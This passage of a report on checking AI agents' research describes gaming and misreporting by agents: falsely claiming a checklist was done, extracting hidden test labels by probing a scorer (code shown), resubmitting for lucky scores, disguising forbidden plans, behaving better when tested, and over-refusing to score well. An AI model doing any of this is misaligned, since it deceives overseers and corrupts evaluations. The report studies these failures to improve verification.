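An agent can turn this into a formality by choosing a break that is sure to make its check fail, such as deleting the results file. A better break changes only what the claim is about. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one such break on 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each candidate fix, their system ran the agent's own test of the bug twice, once with the fix and once with the fix undone. If the test passed both times, the candidate scored zero.

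With this check, the system resolved 52.8% of the issues. Without the run with the fix undone, the rate fell to 47.4%, close to the 46.8% from eight ordinary attempts. Leaving out both the project's existing tests and the check that the agent's test reached the changed lines lowered the rate by only 0.6 points. The full method also used about half as many steps as the eight attempts, partly because it could stop when it had good evidence for a fix.

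**A clean rerun** starts from an empty folder. It can catch a fault Barnes describes, in which an agent changes an early step's script after a later step has used its output. The later result is then out of date, and the researcher doesn't know.

The planted fault is that the agent improves the grader after scoring the old instruction but before scoring the new one. When the final grader is used for both, the rate falls from 33% with the old instruction to 25% with the new one. This 8-point fall misses the threshold.

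A rerun that reuses the saved labels would repeat the mistake. The chatbot's replies also vary, so the plan should set an acceptable difference between runs. This gate requires running the main experiment twice, though it may be possible to repeat only part of a long training run. Shen and colleagues found that code can reproduce the reported numbers and still have a serious problem.

**Tracing** comes last because earlier gates may change the numbers.

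The planted fault is the report's claim that the chatbot still agrees with 96% of users who are right. That is the figure for the old instruction, and the logged figure for the new one is 91%. A program that accepts any number found in the files would miss this error.

Yang and colleagues tested programs that trace numbers and inspect code on 16 small research projects, seven of which had a defect. The programs blocked five of the seven defective projects, at no model cost, but also blocked two of the nine sound ones. Sound projects were therefore about 2.7 times as likely to pass as defective ones. One of the five correct blocks was luck, because the program flagged numbers unrelated to the defect and would have blocked the corrected report too.

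An auditing agent, Codex, then read the files and got all 16 right. Claude Sonnet missed one defect, a division by the wrong sample size, in all six of its reviews. Yang and colleagues suggest blocking work that breaks the code rules but passing warnings about numbers to the auditor, which can recognise a legitimate calculation. The results are probably too favourable, since the researchers planted five of the defects themselves and finalised the programs with these projects in mind.

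### At sign-off

The planted fault is the report's conclusion that the instruction "makes chatbots less sycophantic". The experiment covered only one chatbot, factual questions and a single reply to each. The earlier gates would not catch this fault because the numbers are right.

The sign-off statement might read, "We did not check other chatbots, questions of opinion, or users who repeat a wrong answer after the chatbot corrects them." The person who will rely on the result compares the claim with this list and narrows the claim to what the experiment tested.

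Such a statement is worthless if it is only a call for more research. It is harmful if the agent uses it to excuse skipping work that the plan required, so a person should approve moving anything from the plan to this list. *VeriLoop* requires a written reason and the user's name before a claim can bypass a gate, but it does not verify the agent's report of who gave the approval.

Open questions and failed claims also need to be recorded outside the final report, or they get lost. *Theorist Toolbox* keeps unverified claims in a separate ledger. If a verifier finds no problem, the workflow records that result as evidence and attaches the transcript. Xia and Wang used their system to manage their own paper, and it carried 14 unresolved obstacles from one version to the next. Nobody seems to have measured whether such records change what readers do.

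### Making the agent promise that it has finished

One shortcut is to have the agent confirm that it has done everything. Greenblatt describes trying increasingly strong versions of this in the Redwood Research post. A file of instructions telling the agent to work thoroughly and resist stopping early often had no effect. An exit checklist that made the agent compare its work with the instructions helped somewhat. Requiring it to launch a second agent to review the work helped more.

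Even so, the agent didn't follow the checklist properly until Greenblatt added a stop hook, a program that runs whenever the agent tries to stop. The hook let the agent stop only after the agent had written a particular sentence saying it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

A hook can test for a promise or for the work itself. In outline:

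```python
may_stop = "CHECKLIST COMPLETE" in last_message   # the agent's word
may_stop = planned_runs <= logged_runs            # every planned run is in the log
```

If both lists are Python sets that the agent can't edit, a false statement can't satisfy the second version. That version checks only completeness, though, and many of Greenblatt's tasks had no such list.

The agent also found ways around individual steps. It would fix a few problems from the checklist and skip the rest, so Greenblatt made it start again from the top after every fix. Repeated instructions reduced its habit of writing problems down instead of solving them, but didn't end it. It could use any mention of a budget or of finishing quickly as an excuse to stop, so Greenblatt suggests setting budgets higher than one would otherwise want.

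With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Without one, it skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist and had the software that coordinates the agents run separate checks. Another agent reviews what is missing, then a new worker with an empty context takes over. This mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and the output more bloated. Greenblatt gives no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

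### Asking the agent to attack its own work

Mohsin and colleagues did measure the effect of a similar hook. After the agent submitted a fix, their self-verification hook told it to assume the fix was wrong and look for the reason. The agent was sensibly instructed to work out the right answer from the bug report instead of the code's output, test unusual inputs and make sure the fix removed the cause. It could go through these instructions up to three times.

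| Procedure | Issues resolved | Agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no hook | 189 of 500 (37.8%) | 41,332 |
| Self-verification hook | 184 of 500 (36.8%) | 189,371 |
| Test run with the fix and with it undone | 264 of 500 (52.8%) | 132,697 |

Runs with the hook took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and resolved five fewer issues, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Between 78% and 85% of the extra passes changed no code. The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is much weaker than the best current models, which may make better use of such a prompt.

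Training helped where prompting hadn't. Mohsin and colleagues rewarded the model for writing tests that fail on incorrect fixes. On a fixed set of fixes, 68% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones passed the original model's tests, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. After training, 80% and 12.6% passed, a ratio of about 6.3.

The timing of a check may matter too. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) automatically tested changes to the software around an agent and kept those that helped. On one memory benchmark, an auditor that reviewed finished answers rewrote 82 of 120, correcting 5 and spoiling 9. On another, it changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse, in some cases by replacing a correct answer with a hedge. Hooks that acted once, when the agent tried to stop, had no effect.

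Checks on intermediate results did better. One check compared each note with its source when the agent saved it, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. Switching off the early checks in the final systems lowered the score from 70.8 to 64.1 on one benchmark and from 75.1% to 73.2% on another. The evidence against late checks is weaker, because the counts are small and one complete system with final auditors scored 82.2%, slightly higher than the 80.3% for the version the researchers kept.

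Early gates can be ineffective or too strict. One required the agent, before changing a file, to state what its code must preserve and write a script to test it. In development, the gate had nothing to block because the agent's instructions already asked for both, and it missed edits that the agent made through scripts. An early version of another gate was so strict that the agent could give an answer in only two of six runs.

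### Trying to prove the claim wrong

Barnes recommends "falsification tests", another name for mutation testing, and suggests having agents write them. Barnes also proposes the PROOF Ladder, a six-level scale for how well researchers have monitored an AI's part in a project. The lowest level requires results to be consistent, under version control and verified by a person. The highest requires a public archive, and several independent researchers must have regenerated the results. Barnes has written software to help projects reach the third level. Barnes gives no evidence that projects at higher levels have fewer errors, and says the scale doesn't measure whether results are true.

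Fa and Culjak (2026) propose in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that every claim from an agent's data analysis should come with the best attempt to refute it, and that reviewers should use agents to attack the main conclusion. They argue that agents make refutation as easy as analysis, so there is less excuse for leaving it out.

In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same health survey with instructions to reach opposite conclusions. One found that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer symptoms of depression (*p* = 0.0006). The other found no association (*p* = 0.855). The results don't really conflict, because the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first. Its 95% interval ran from −0.0050 to 0.0060 points on the depression scale per unit of vitamin D, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.0045. But the example does show that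 an agent can find a defensible analysis for the conclusion it was told to reach.

Fa and Culjak haven't tested their standard, but they point to a related system, POPPER, that others have tested. POPPER designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and limits the rate of false positives. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time. However, it has only analysed existing databases, and such analysis can't replace a new experiment when the data are misleading.

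In the sycophancy experiment, an adversarial agent could start with the list of things nobody checked. It might have each user repeat the wrong answer after the chatbot corrects it. If the sycophancy rates were then 55% with the old instruction and 54% with the new one, the improvement would almost disappear when users insisted.

Attacks like this can use many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Parashar and colleagues tried an agent that wrote failing tests for finished code. It improved results on two development tasks but used 18 to 43 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent.

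### How much checking a small task deserves

The gates in the example take a person 100 minutes and more than double the number of chatbot replies. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the probability of a serious fault (*p*), the chance that the gates catch it (*d*) and the loss from relying on a bad result (*L*):

expected saving = *p* × *d* × *L*

If there is a 10% chance of a fault and the gates catch 80% of faults, it is worth spending about five minutes on checking when a mistake would waste one hour. If the instruction is going into a product and a mistake would waste 500 hours of work, the same gates save 40 hours on average.

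More gates also stop more sound work. If each of eight gates wrongly stops 5% of sound work, and their errors are independent, together they stop about a third of sound work. So it makes sense to let only the most reliable gates block work and to treat the others as warnings.

For a rough answer that only one person will use, the log and the coverage check are worth keeping because they take almost no effort. Making one deliberate break and asking the agent directly what it left out add a few minutes. Xia and Wang's system has a similar fast path for exploratory work that isn't yet meant for a paper.

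The main risk of a fast path is that someone later uses the rough answer for something important. The file should list the skipped gates so that the next person can run them before relying on the answer.

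## Applying the gates to automated safety research

The sycophancy experiment in the previous section could pass every gate and still not show how the chatbot behaves in real conversations, which is what the developer wants to know. Passing would establish only that the new instruction made the chatbot agree with fewer wrong answers in 200 test prompts.

For sycophancy, that gap is manageable because the developer can read a sample of real conversations later and change the instruction if it isn't working. The gap is much wider in the many safety studies meant to predict how a very capable model will behave when it could do serious harm. Nobody can safely put the model in that position to find out, so researchers measure a stand-in, such as honesty in a staged conversation, and then have to judge how much it reveals about the behaviour they care about. Testing a discount function doesn't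 require that judgement, because the tester can run it on the same prices that customers will pay.

Logs, reruns and traced numbers make it more likely that a reported score is right, but they don't lower the chance that an unsafe model would get the same score.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A small model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. On the main dataset, each label states which of two chatbot replies is better. The agents had to find a training method that lets the larger model, the student, do much better than its teacher. Their score was

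performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. With a teacher at 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a student at 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between teacher and ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

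They also found several ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On maths questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- On coding questions, agents worked out which model had written each solution, since some models were right more often. They also simply ran the code to see whether it worked.
- Agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
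- Agents extracted hidden test labels from the scoring server.

The last trick needs no access to the answers. If a question has two possible answers and the agent has chosen A, it can change that one answer and ask for a new score:

```python
flipped = {**predictions, 17: "B"}    # same answers, except question 17
label = "B" if score(flipped) > score(predictions) else "A"
```

The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

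None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but does not explain how. The usual check, testing on new questions, would have missed some of them. Each dataset had a second test set with different or harder questions, and methods that used the shortcuts did well on those too. For example, the most common answer is apparently a good guess on hard maths questions as well.

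Deliberate breakage is a better check here, such as replacing the teacher's labels with random ones and rerunning the method. If the score stays the same, the method isn't learning from the teacher. That would be a reason to read the code, but it wouldn't prove cheating, because the rules allowed methods that draw on what the student already knows.

Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work. At looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same tricks. With unlimited submissions, as in the Arcadia runs, the winning score is partly due to luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was really a validation set.

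The transfer tests are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers took two methods that agents had designed on the chat data, so neither could have had a maths or coding shortcut built in, and applied them to maths and coding, changing only the settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other recovered 0.75 on maths and made coding worse.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system gave a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the study, it tested a different method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap. The best method has apparently not been tried at that scale.

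### Ten alignment failures

The second study is closer to ordinary safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to behave better. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

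The set-up has many of the gates described earlier. Before training, an agent has to describe its method in a short, results-free paper that it can't change afterwards. One monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model. Another compares the code with the paper. A separate program does the scoring and refuses code that has changed since it was approved.

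Each failure has three to five benchmarks. The researchers calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closes on each benchmark, then take the geometric mean of the results. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, its geometric mean is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 60%. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking), according to the charts in Anthropic's first version of the paper.

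The researchers then added further checks, and each makes a different innocent explanation for the high scores less likely.

| Check | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several benchmarks scored together | The method only fits one benchmark | It fits all the benchmarks that the agents could aim at |
| Hidden benchmark | The agents tuned their method to the test | All the benchmarks miss the same behaviour |
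| Conversation with an AI auditor | The gain appears only on benchmark questions | The auditor and judge miss the behaviour too |
| Larger model | The method works on only one small model | It fails on models far larger than either |
| Tests of general ability | The model behaves better only because training broke it | Moderate losses, or losses in other skills |
| Ideas from 28 researchers | Any expert's first idea would have done as well | Experts could win if they had time to experiment |

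**Testing on several benchmarks** was essential. When agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material that a model reads) with only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

The operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden benchmark. For each of the ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark. For some failures, though, the hidden benchmark was another part of one the agents already knew. For power seeking, it was a set of unseen games from the same collection. The researchers also used the hidden scores to choose which methods to test further, so those scores couldn't serve as the final test.

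**The audit** was the final test. An AI auditor invents a new scenario and talks to the model for up to five turns, and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. The methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation. But the size of the improvement didn't always match the benchmarks. Anthropic gives the scores for three-turn audits of two failures:

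| Failure | Gap closed on the benchmarks | Audit score, untrained | Audit score, best method | Gap closed in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |

The last column is the fall in the score divided by the distance from the untrained score to 1. The two scales measure different things, so the percentages needn't agree exactly, but someone who saw only the 82% would be far too optimistic about deception. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit (5.4) as the winner, so the later gains on the benchmarks may have had little to do with honesty in conversation.

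The larger model in the deception test had 9 billion parameters, 4.5 times as many as the original's 2 billion. For the other failures, the ratio ranged from 1.8 to 4.7. The gains carried over to the larger models, but all these models are small by current standards.

**The tests of general ability** could catch only large losses. A method failed only if its loss was statistically clear, which on these tests meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though every one scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic acknowledges that the check rules out a collapse but can't certify that ability is unchanged. The first version of the paper said that the methods preserved general ability, which the revised version changed to "largely preserving".

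A more obvious way to look safe is to refuse everything. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers also measured refusals of harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission scored 48.0 but failed that check, and the best one that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, the agents' most successful method would have been to make the model less helpful.

**The comparison with researchers** covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea but couldn't test it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, but it does show that the agents can find useful methods for about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers received.

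After the runs, another monitor read the agents' transcripts and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers reported none of them as a winning method. The count includes only cheating the monitor detected, and Anthropic notes that these agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

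None of the checks shows how a model behaves when it has no reason to think it is being tested. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could pass the benchmarks, the hidden benchmark and the audit. peralice's honeypot experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 showed that this is a practical concern. The study also couldn't cover failures that have no benchmark, and it didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

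Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This took about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples. However, the agent was working directly to improve the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

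### The AI Security Institute's argument

Both studies chose problems with a score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that most of the important questions don't have one. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research to show that the next is safe. They argue that it could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence of safety even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Their argument has four main premises.

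**A safety assessment depends on tasks that people are bad at judging.** Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no precise definition of success and that people systematically misjudge. Other fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to check. Their two examples of the hard kind from safety research are deciding what a stand-in reveals about a model's real behaviour and combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk. They also cite the ether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists wrongly believed carried light. This example shows that a whole field can be wrong, but not how often that happens.

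**The remaining errors will be the ones that reviewers miss.** Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so it removes the errors that people notice. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and that training removes nine tenths of the obvious errors:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss |
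|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 |
| After training | 1 | 10 | 1.9 of 11 (17%) | 9.1 |

The work has improved, and reviewers miss slightly fewer errors than before. But the review is now much less useful, and a manager who remembers when it caught half the errors will trust it too much. The number of missed errors would rise only if training also turned obvious errors into subtle ones, or if agents produced much more research. Bowkis and colleagues think both could happen.

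Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent builds a test for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goal, and names the file `scheming_test.py`. A reviewer could read every line of the test and find nothing wrong, but a model that can see the file name can infer the test's purpose. Scheming and honest models would then both behave well, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

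A simple control for this mistake is to rerun the test with a neutral name such as `task_4.py`. If the model behaves worse, the old name was revealing that it was a test. If nothing changes, there may still be other clues. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can recognise who wrote a text from signs that a human reviewer wouldn't notice.

**The evidence is correlated.** Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share mistakes, and their studies may all depend on the same assumption.

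**Waiting for mistakes to show up is unsafe.** In most fields, a wrong result eventually conflicts with a later experiment or with practice. In this plan, an overly optimistic assessment leads to the release of an unsafe model, and the mistake may be discovered only through the harm it causes.

The second premise has the least direct support. Bowkis and colleagues cite agents that oversell their work and cheat on impossible tasks, but they also say many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. They don't compare how often reviewers miss errors in AI and human research. Their argument doesn't establish what that comparison would show, but it is a good reason to make the comparison before relying on reviewers.

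### Ten studies with one flaw

The third premise is the easiest to put into numbers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented.

Suppose that a safe model always passes each study and an unsafe one passes a third of the time. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the ten studies are independent, ten passes have a ratio of

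3¹⁰ = 59,049

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten share a flaw that lets any model pass. An unsafe model can pass all ten because of the flaw or, if there isn't one, by luck:

P(ten passes if the model is unsafe) = 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

likelihood ratio ≈ 1 / 0.05 = 20

| Studies passed | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
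| 2 | 9 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 243 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 20.0 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 20.0 |

For someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the calculation that assumes independence gives a 1 in 59,050 chance that it is unsafe. Accounting for the possible flaw raises that chance to 1 in 21. The first figure is therefore too low by a factor of almost 3,000, even if all ten papers are correct about their own experiments.

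After about five studies, more of the same kind add almost nothing. A single study that can't have the flaw would add much more. If its ratio is also 3, it raises the total from 20 to 60. Examining the shared assumption directly also helps. If that lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1%, the limit rises from 20 to 100.

Before accepting a large body of evidence, a reviewer should list what the studies have in common: the model that designed them, the model that judged them, the data and the main assumptions. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code and also served as the monitor that approved it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. Adding a different judge would be more useful than running another hundred conversations with the same one.

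The 5% is hard to know. Some shared assumptions are easy to see, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that others will be unknown, and that the links between studies can change as models become more capable. Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers simplifies the calculation, but the result then depends on which papers the agent picks.

### Replies to the argument

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, separates empirical research, such as training a model and measuring what it does, from conceptual research, such as deciding what would count as good evidence of safety. Carlsmith is more optimistic about the empirical kind because people have long experience of evaluating experiments in other sciences. Agents that do empirical research well could also provide evidence that makes the conceptual questions easier to judge.

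Most of the gates in this report work as well on safety experiments as on any others, which is good reason to think that automated safety research can be checked. The gates do less to address the main concern of Bowkis and colleagues, which is the step from a sound experiment to a conclusion about a model in use. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that apparently routine experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

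The other reply is that agents are already making progress on failures that researchers can measure. Chen and colleagues mention the Institute's argument and say that their own problem is comparatively safe to automate, because methods are judged on benchmarks chosen in advance. That is an advantage, and less sycophantic or more jailbreak-resistant models are worth having even if the harder questions remain unsolved. But people still have to choose the benchmarks and decide what a high score means. The choice can matter a lot. In the deception result, the same method closed 82% of the gap on one measure and 28% on another.

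### Can models judge safety research?

If agents are to take over the harder judgements, someone has to measure how well they make them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one such judgement, which is deciding which of two proposals for safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only comparisons where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points, which leaves 92 pairs of proposals.

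Even on these fairly clear cases, another researcher would agree with the benchmark only an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models were close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. As evidence about which proposal experts would prefer, a researcher's choice has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 (0.77 / 0.23), while Fable 5's has a ratio of 1.5 (0.60 / 0.40).

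Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. But the results suggest that a model can be very good at carrying out tasks and still be poor at judging research proposals.

Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its assigned question, and too little to whether the research is worth doing. An agent that does this would tend to approve a well-written plan to measure the wrong thing.

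The benchmark also relies on a stand-in, agreement with researchers, who may share mistaken ideas about which research is useful. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends as a control for its judgement, since the outcomes are known but the model hasn't seen them. They also suggest planting errors in a collection of research papers and counting how many the reviewers find with and without help from agents. Until agents do well on tests like these, a person should choose the stand-in and write the claim that depends on it, even if agents do all the work in between.
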